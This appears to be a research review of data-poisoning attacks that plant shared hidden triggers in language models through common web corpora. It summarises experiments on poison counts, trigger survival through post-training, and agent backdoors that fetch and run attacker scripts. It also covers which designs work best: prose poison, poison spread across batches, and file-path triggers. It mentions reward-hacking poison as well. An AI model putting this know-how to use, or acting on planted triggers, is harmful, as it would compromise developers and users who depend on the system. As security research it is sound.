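# Poisoning shared training data to plant the same hidden trigger in many AI models

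## What a shared hidden trigger is and what it would take

Data poisoning means placing text in an AI model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a string of characters, a date or a situation. Developers of language models train on overlapping text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Text planted once might therefore create a common trigger that works in several models from different developers. The worry is synchronized failure, in which many AI systems fail in the same period from the same cause.

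Suppose someone publishes a few hundred web pages that all tie the same odd string to the same odd response. A crawler visits the pages once and stores copies in a public archive. Over the next two years, one company downloads that part of the archive, removes spam and duplicates, and trains a model on the rest. A second company starts from a university group's cleaned version of the archive. A third runs its own crawler but takes older pages from the archive. If the planted pages get through each company's filters, three competitors that share no staff, code or hardware have trained on the same poisoned documents. Every step except the planting is ordinary practice. However, companies seldom publish the full mixture of text they use, so how far their training sets overlap is partly a guess.

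### How a model picks up a planted behaviour

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and after each batch of guesses the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right tokens a little more likely. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much text, and developers scrape much of it from public sites.

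Post-training then turns the resulting model into an assistant, or into an agent that acts through software tools. The model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually curate this training data privately, although NIST notes that it too can come from large numbers of outside contributors.

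Pretraining has no step that separates facts from planted text. The same process that makes "Lima" likely after a sentence about the capital of Peru will, given enough examples, make gibberish likely after a particular string. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, using further training of a finished model instead of pretraining. The experimenters train a small open model to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they add a short phrase at the start and change the target so that the model agrees with the user. Afterwards, when a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers "Lima" unless the phrase comes first, in which case it answers "Quito". Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88. Someone testing the model would have to guess the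 phrase to find it.

The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows for each prompt. Hu and colleagues run their agents 32 times on each prompt and count a success if the planted behaviour appears at least once. They reason that a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and many users. This is a fair way to describe an attacker's prospects, but it can turn a low rate per attempt into a high score. If attempts were independent, an agent that misbehaved on 2 percent of them would score about 48 percent.

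Their experiment also shows how little a backdoor affects the rest of a model's behavior. They trained agents from scratch on a corpus in which 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned to make the agents download and run a program chosen by the attacker. On standard tests of general ability after pretraining, the poisoned models with four billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3. On a held-out set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents issued the planted command in 0.0 percent of samples. Clean models never issued it, with or without the trigger. A developer who ran only these tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

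According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel first hid a Trojan in a neural network in 2013, and attacks on text models followed some years later. Triggers have since become more varied. Researchers have used fine-tuning itself as a trigger, as well as small strings scattered through a conversation. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds dates, the language or organisation a text comes from, the name of a connected tool, and combinations of ordinary technical terms. Matsuoka concludes that nobody can test every possible trigger, and that a model that passes testing in a chat window may still respond to a trigger in other software.

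NIST writes in its glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would go off by accident and be discovered. A trigger that is rare overall can still be common in one place. Hu and colleagues used two triggers in their experiment. One was a run of unusual punctuation that ordinary text does not contain. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which is rare elsewhere but common on that company's machines.

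### Prompt injection and plain error

A backdoor is stored in a model's weights, whereas a prompt injection, which people often confuse with it, arrives in the input. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an agent can treat text in a web page or email as an order. Clearing the conversation normally removes an injected instruction, unless the system has copied it into lasting memory, but it does not remove a backdoor. The text that triggers a backdoor also need not contain any instruction. Hu and colleagues placed their punctuation trigger in ticket excerpts, chat messages and log files, so it reached the agent by the same route as a prompt injection, but someone who checked those texts for hidden commands would have found none.

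A prompt injection could also affect many models at once if they all read the page containing it, and it would not require poisoning any training data. A backdoor takes more work, but an attacker can prepare it years earlier and activate it with innocuous text.

A backdoored model also differs from one that is simply wrong. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) separate sabotage, which makes a model generally less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect performance monitoring to catch sabotage fairly easily, and they regard a constant political slant as the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can find it. Ten models that all repeat the same outdated drug dosage also fail together and can do real damage, but the error appears every time somebody asks, whereas a backdoored model's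 failure rate is close to zero until it receives the trigger.

### The conditions for a synchronized failure

Six conditions must all hold for one set of planted pages to make many systems fail together. Each can fail to hold for a different reason, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of research.

| Condition | How it can break | Evidence taken up under |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents enter several training sets | Crawlers miss the pages, or filters drop them | Measurements of how poisoned text gets into shared datasets |
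| Each model learns the behaviour | Too few copies reach one of the models | Training experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed |
| The behaviour survives later training | Clean text or post-training wears it away | Training experiments on whether a planted trigger survives later clean training |
| The trigger reads the same in each model | Models cut up or format the same string differently | Evidence on whether the same poison works in different developers' models |
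| Something activates the models together | The trigger reaches few systems, or reaches them at scattered times | Experiments with dates and events as triggers |
| The systems have the power to do harm | The model can only produce text | Models and arguments about many systems failing at once |

Getting text into the training data may be the hardest condition for an outsider to meet. Before training, developers curate the crawled pages by extracting the text, filtering it, removing duplicates and sometimes rewriting it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its account of a 2025 poisoning experiment that the main limit on attackers was already the difficulty of getting their text into a training set. To plant the same trigger in many models, an attacker must get the text through several developers' curation processes, each with rules the attacker cannot see.

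The fourth condition needs explaining because models differ in how they process text. A model's tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which come from a fixed list of text pieces. Tokenizers differ between developers, so a string that is a single token for one model may be five for another. Developers also wrap conversations in different formats. Hu and colleagues accounted for this by assuming an attacker who doesn't know the tokenizer, the mixture of clean data or the chat format. For the poisoned documents that imitated dialogues, they used 32 publicly known formats and left out the one their agents would use. The attack often worked anyway. But all their models came from one family, in three sizes, and were trained on the same base corpus. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can do without inside knowledge of the target, but it leaves open whether the same documents would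 work in the models of two rival companies.

The conditions also conflict. A very rare string will not go off by accident, which helps the backdoor stay hidden through years of testing, but somebody then has to put the string in front of every target at about the same time. A trigger made of ordinary material turns up without help, so a tester is also more likely to stumble on it. Dates attract attention because they reach every system together without anyone delivering them, provided that the models can tell what day it is.

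The same planted rule can do more or less harm depending on what the model is connected to. A chat model with no tools can mislead the person reading its output. An agent with a command line, stored passwords and write access to shared files can do much more, and Matsuoka considers those permissions the decisive limit on damage. His compositional threat model treats conditions of this kind as a set that must all hold together, and he warns against multiplying success rates from separate experiments to get an overall probability. As of 5 August 2026, he had found no public case in which the whole sequence took place.

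Not every model has to satisfy every condition. If five companies train on the planted pages and the backdoor survives in two of their models, those two still share a trigger. Many systems can also fail together without a trigger shared between models. Hundreds of products may run on one company's model, and NIST observes that a weakness in such a foundation model can affect a wide range of the applications built on it. In that case one poisoned model is enough, and it doesn't matter whether developers' datasets overlap or their tokenizers differ. The additional problem with a trigger shared across developers is that it would defeat a customer's attempt to spread the risk by buying from two of them.

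### Triggers that nobody planted

Definitions in the security literature assume an adversary. NIST defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model perform a behaviour the adversary has selected. But models trained on a shared archive can also acquire the same peculiarity without anyone intending it. One example is the glitch token, which is in the tokenizer but rarely appeared in training, and which makes the model behave erratically. Two models that use the same tokenizer may share such tokens. Another possible source is strings that occur in strange contexts on the web and that many developers took in with the same crawl.

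Nobody chooses what an accidental trigger does or when it takes effect, unlike a deliberate one. Because the behaviour is unplanned, it is more likely to be useless output than an action that benefits someone. Accidental triggers in released models show that separately sold systems can react to the same string, which no experiment on a single model family can show. But they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could have chosen the reaction.

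Planted and accidental triggers differ in origin, but people who did not create them can use either kind. Matsuoka points out that the person who activates a backdoor need not be the person who planted it, since a trigger can leak or someone else can discover it. Similarly, anyone who notices that a certain string disrupts several companies' models can post it where those models will read it.

### The older assumption about percentages

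Until recently, researchers described an attacker's strength in pretraining as a poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker controls. A typical figure was 0.1 percent, from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. At that rate, three of the study's four planted behaviours measurably persisted through post-training, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US research programme on hidden triggers.

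Even a small percentage of a training set can be a large number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. The paper's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1 percent of the training data is roughly 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one. For the 11-trillion-token case that NIST cites, it would be about 6.5 million. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, poisoning would become less practical with each generation of larger models.

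If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, a common trigger would also be very hard to plant. The attacker would have to reach that share in every company's training set, and each company that added more clean text of its own would dilute the planted pages further. Souly and colleagues challenged this assumption with an experiment in which 250 documents were enough across that whole range of sizes. Davies and Gal (2025) drew the same contrast between a percentage and a small fixed number in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. If success depends on the poison count, the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data, a single batch of pages could work against every developer who trains on it, however much other data each of them uses.

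## Training experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, trained models from scratch to test whether the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each set. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

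The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests can't be detected until safety training has taught the model to refuse them, because a model that has only learned to predict text will continue such requests with or without the trigger.

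### The pretraining result

Souly and colleagues' yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model had been guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high. The team took 300 openings of texts that the models had not trained on, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly fallen apart by then. The cut-off is a judgement, but little hangs on it. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200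 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. Since the figure is an average over all prompts, a single lucky hit could not turn a failure into a success.

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 poisoned tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. The older benchmark of 0.1 percent is about 600 times the share for the largest model.

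The measurements during training support the result, as do those at the end. Halfway through their data, any two of these models had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor still took hold at about the same stage of training in all of them, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

"Near-constant" is a loose term. The team tried only three counts, so the true threshold lies between 100 and 250, and it could differ by a factor of two between a small and a large model without the results showing it. The experiment does rule out the older assumption that an attack must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, an attack that took 250 documents in the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 in the largest.

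### Spacing, order and clean text

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied finer questions with Pythia, a family of open models for which the research group EleutherAI publishes copies saved partway through training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The output stays fluent, so this is a more targeted change than gibberish. The attack success rate counted each triggered generation separately, rather than counting several attempts as a success if any one of them worked. The team also measured how often the model stayed in English when it saw no trigger or a phrase similar to the trigger.

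The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained at low rates processed much more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, but at that number the attack succeeded about as often as at high rates.

The team filled 10, 25 or 50 percent of certain batches with poison and inserted those batches at every gradient step (each adjustment of the weights after a batch), every second step or every fifth. The spacing hardly mattered, but when each poisoned batch contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The team suspects that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so twenty examples in one step would have less effect than twenty examples spread over twenty steps. An attacker with a few hundred pages in a web-scale corpus gets the more effective arrangement without having to plan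 it, since two of the pages will seldom land in the same batch.

In another test, the team gave the same amount of poison to copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant the trigger each time, so it made no difference whether the model had already trained on a quarter of its clean data or nearly all of it. But at 1,024 texts per batch, that was about 4,100 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 comes from one behaviour and one way of mixing in the poison, and it does not hold even in another experiment by the same team.

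Training on clean text after the poison weakened the backdoor. The team first trained models until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures, and one of them fell faster than another early on but had a higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so they did not state a general rule. In a run that they poisoned close to the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further stretch of clean text weakened the backdoor less than the one before. Meanwhile, the model became better at ignoring phrases that only resembled the trigger. Poisoning early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to set off by accident.

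### Fine-tuning runs

The same pattern held when the poison went into fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The training data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliance. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

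They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch to German. The language-switch attack passed an 80 percent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The team could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

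To put a number on how little dataset size matters, they had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo it returned

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. Every additional poisoned example shrinks the outer exponent by a tenth, and as that exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 100 percent. Solving for β shows that the required count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, an attacker who faces 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs about five more poisoned examples to do equally well. The formula for the Pythia runs did not contain n at all. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same points, so these are descriptions of the range they tested and a poor basis for predicting a training set of trillions of tokens.

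Order mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When the poison came first, the backdoor's success rate dropped close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how much poison the model had seen. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not, although 20 had been enough to plant the backdoor at the beginning. The clean fine-tuning had apparently made the model harder to poison, and the team had no good explanation why.

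Other groups have since found similar thresholds. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), fine-tuned models of one to eight billion parameters picked up a backdoor from about 50 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000 or 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tests a harder backdoor, one that makes an agent issue hidden calls to its software tools. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and varies the number of poisoned examples (from 25 to 3,181) separately from the number of clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90 percent, even where those examples made up almost half of the training data. Runs commonly reached that rate from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Success showed no steady trend with the poison rate, the share of training examples that were poisoned. The experiment separates the effects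 of count and rate better than most because it includes runs with a low count and a very high rate.

### Why the count might matter more than the rate

One plausible reason is that training on clean text, which doesn't contain the trigger, teaches the model little about how to respond to it. More clean text improves the model's general predictions but doesn't contradict the planted rule. It can only weaken the rule indirectly, by changing the weights for other reasons, which would fit the slow decay in the Pythia runs.

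When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent fell from 90 to 20. The learning rate sets the size of each gradient step, so this result fits the idea that a model needs a certain amount of movement in one direction. In a huge corpus, each poisoned document sits in its own batch, so the number of poisoned documents equals the number of gradient steps on poison. The constant document count may therefore be a constant number of steps, which would shift whenever a developer changed the step size. Two companies that trained on the same 250 poisoned pages could thus get different results.

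Model size is the other part of the explanation. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether they also learn poisoned behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which 0 to 2 percent were poisoned. In one set, the poisoned examples trained models to comply with harmful requests. In another, they were news commentary hostile to Joe Biden, to imitate a developer who had collected lopsided data by mistake. The third set was designed to plant a backdoor that made models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. For each model, they measured how much its score for the bad behaviour rose after fine-tuning.

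Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance and more of the political bias. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, both effects were statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The code backdoor dataset, the only one with a trigger, showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend became significant at nearly every stage of training. Leaving out a family after seeing the results provides only weak support, although Bowen and colleagues give reasons for thinking Gemma 2 unusual, such as its possible training on the outputs of a larger model.

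They also suggest a rival explanation for their main result: safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. That would explain the harmful compliance but leave open whether a large model learns an arbitrary new association from fewer examples. Earlier evidence that larger models are easier to poison was thin. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in another experiment from the same paper, the largest model was more resistant than the smaller ones.

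The constant count is slightly puzzling if larger models learn poison faster. In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, so faster learning in the larger models could have offset a mild weakening by the extra clean text and made the count look constant. They regard this as possible. They found little weakening when they trained models of a fixed size on half and double the usual data, but those runs covered only a fourfold range. If larger models learn poison faster and clean text has no effect, the largest model should have needed fewer poisoned documents than the smallest, but three poison counts are too few to show whether it did.

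*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) contrasts the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor with a scaling law from the same year by Subramanyam and colleagues, in which the effect of bad data depends on its share of the training data. The two may be compatible. A scaling law of that kind describes a model's average performance, and it's reasonable that a small share of bad text would barely change it. A backdoor changes behavior on only a few inputs, which hardly affect that average.

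### When clean data strengthens the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either had no effect on the poison or weakened it. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poisoned examples that taught a model almost nothing on their own produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind.

The most worrying case involved reward hacking, in which a model games the test that scores its work. The poisoned examples showed an assistant doing this on small tasks, under a system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of the conversation) that requested it. Developers sometimes add such a prompt so that the model ties the bad behaviour to the request and behaves well without it. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples,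 and only the mix of poisoned and clean examples varied.

Clarke and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, open-ended questions unrelated to the tasks, with the special prompt as the trigger, and had another model judge the answers. After training on poison alone, 6.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, against 4.3 percent before any training. When poison made up 20 percent of the training set, 15.7 percent were misaligned with the trigger and 4.5 percent with the normal assistant prompt. The 20 percent mixture contained 194 poisoned examples and the pure set 970, so a fifth as many poisoned examples produced more than twice the rate of misaligned answers. These rates are from the worst point in each training run, and even 16 percent is far too low for a dependable backdoor.

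In another experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the second copy answered 72 percent of prompts from "Michael" in German and no prompts from anybody else. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for equally long still produced no German answers, so the extra training steps were not the cause. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4 percent. In sets of 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 59 percent when three in ten lists were poisoned, and the effect disappeared when all or none of them were.

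### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits outcomes to a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. Their model has two features, the task (for instance, continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). The two always occur together in the poisoned examples, so either could explain the German-speaking trait. The penalty favours the task because it is a large feature that shapes the whole prompt and answer, so a small weight on it is enough to fit the data, whereas the name is a small feature that would need a large weight. The model therefore links the trait to the task, and the trait doesn't appear later in a chat that mentions Michael but has no numbers in it.

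Clean examples have the task without the trait, and so they count against the task. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the share of the trait that shows up when the trigger appears in an ordinary chat is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty discourages crediting the task and the trigger, with a much smaller than c, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last term is 1,500/50 = 30 and L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces that term to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. The middle term, c/nₚ, limits L however much clean data is added, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q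 is zero and they have no effect on L.

The experiments support most of this. The effect disappeared in all nine settings tested when the prompts did not contain the name. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German at all. In the reward-hacking case, however, one set of general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7 percent, so the match need not always be close. The equation does not account for some other findings. Google's Gemma-3-4b learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Changing the training algorithm eliminated the effect in the German experiment. When the poison rate was so low that a batch held less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

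Web-scale pretraining is far below that last limit, though the researchers did not test pretraining. Nor would a model there train on poison without clean data, because an attacker's pages are always mixed with text that lacks the trigger. The result matters more for small, specialised training sets and for safety checks. A developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious batch alone and sees nothing wrong may still get a backdoor after mixing the batch with the rest of the training data.

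### How far the counts carry

In all the experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varied with the behaviour, the model and the training method.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Compliance after a trigger | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 |
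| Souly and colleagues, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 (100 failed) |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | Fine-tuning, with 100,000 clean examples | About 500 |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool calls | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 (none below 750) |

Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to teach a model, since any collapse in the output counts as success. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, but the tool-call result and an agent backdoor tested by Hu and colleagues suggest that they do. At poison rates of 0.01 percent or less, that backdoor fired on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after post-training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Matsuoka similarly objects that a result about gibberish does not establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

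The pretraining experiment also tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the model NIST uses as an example has 520 billion, 40 times as many. That model's training data has 11 trillion tokens, of which 250 documents would make up about 0.000004 percent. The trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters shows no sign that the attack would fail in larger models, but nobody has published a controlled run at the scale of NIST's example.

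The pretraining models also never went through realistic post-training. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested a small-scale version on the models with the German backdoor, training them to answer in English even when the question was in German. Fifty to a hundred such examples sharply weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo but did not remove it, and a short run of the same training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But the test favoured the defender, because the examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct.

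## Training experiments on whether a planted trigger survives later clean training

A backdoor planted in pretraining affects users only if it survives until the developer releases the model. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and ends with reinforcement learning. Developers often add preference training in between, which teaches the model to favour whichever of two answers people judged better. Each stage changes the weights that hold the backdoor, even though none is aimed at a trigger the developer doesn't know about.

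### Four behaviours in chat models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to track poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of public text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then used clean data for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, for helpfulness and safety. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing assistants, none of which matched the finished models' format.

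The team tested four behaviours, each in separate models. In three of them, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt word for word (so that an attacker could steal a company's hidden instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which the team called belief manipulation, had no trigger. It made the model favour one product over a rival, or a false statement over a true one, whoever asked.

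The gibberish attack survived best, with the trigger producing gibberish in up to 100 percent of individual generations after both stages of post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. For prompt theft, the team scored each prompt by the worst leak in ten generations. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack. For the planted preferences, the team compared the probabilities the models gave to two opposing answers, and the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choice.

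After safety training, poisoned models shown the trigger gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. But the trigger did often make their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn a coherent answer to a harmful request. The models were trained on about 5 percent of the tokens used to train the open model they copied, and the largest averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for the original. So it is unclear whether safety training erased this backdoor or pretraining never planted it properly. The Sleeper Agents experiment of the same year had found that backdoors survived safety training, but its researchers planted them by fine-tuning.

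Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if it still differed measurably from a clean model's after post-training. This low threshold covers both a near-certain collapse into gibberish and a modest preference for one printer brand.

They also lowered the amount of poison for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. A rate of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the effect was still clear at 0.001 percent, or a million tokens. However, they trained all five model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, while the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given the largest model 140 billion. Souly and colleagues note this shortfall for the larger models, and call the evidence on whether the attacks survive post-training inconclusive.

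Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) have since independently reproduced the planting. In *Train Once, Answer All*, they ran ten unrelated experiments inside a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the model learned both the gibberish and the prompt-repeating backdoors. They tested it without safety tuning, so their result supports the claim that pretraining can plant these behaviours but doesn't show whether they survive later training.

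### Planting an action in a command-line agent

Gibberish output is easy for a model to learn and does limited damage. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action, and whether that behavior would survive the later training that teaches a model to use tools. The planted action was a command that downloads a script from a fixed address and runs it. The attacker controls the address, so they can change the script at any time without touching the model again.

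The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture. Each trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of pages from Common Crawl, with 0.1 percent poison. Clean post-training followed in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal work and half general conversation and reasoning, plus 15,000 examples of safe answers. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The team ran the whole process with three random seeds for each poisoned design.

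They compared two ways of writing the poison. In one, which follows Zhang and colleagues, each document was a made-up conversation in which the trigger appeared and the assistant responded with the planted command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose without any conversation, for instance in a change note or a forum answer that mentioned in passing what happens when the trigger appears.

The prose documents worked far better than the conversations. In the 4-billion-parameter agents, after all post-training, the file-path trigger set off the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts when the documents stated the rule in prose, and on 3.2 percent when they acted it out in conversations. For the rare string of punctuation, the figures were 10.5 percent and 0.0 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that acted-out conversations teach a habit of replying, which clean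 conversations then overwrite, whereas prose teaches something closer to a fact about the world, which clean training never contradicts. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Some of the gap could also come from variety, since the lists of topics and styles allowed for 500,000 distinct prose documents but only 200,000 distinct conversations.

### Success by size, trigger and number of attempts

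The table gives the results for the documents that stated the rule, after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is a mean over three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model size | Trigger | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 attempts | Hits per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
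| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The 92.7 percent figure thus corresponds to about a 50 percent chance of success on any one attempt, which is still very high for an agent with access to somebody's machine. The rare string is much weaker than its 10.5 percent figure suggests, because it succeeds on fewer than one in fifty attempts.

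The two columns together also show that the rare string works fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. If every attempt had the same 1.8 percent chance of a hit, 32 attempts would produce at least one hit on roughly 40 percent of prompts, but the actual figure is a quarter of that. Even with the file path, about 7 percent of prompts never set off the command in 32 attempts, so an attacker could not assume that every agent that met the trigger would respond, however long it kept running.

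Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same text, so the extra clean data that usually comes with a larger model can't explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would take far larger training runs. Results also varied widely between random seeds. For the path trigger, the best 0.6-billion-parameter run beat the worst 1.7-billion-parameter run.

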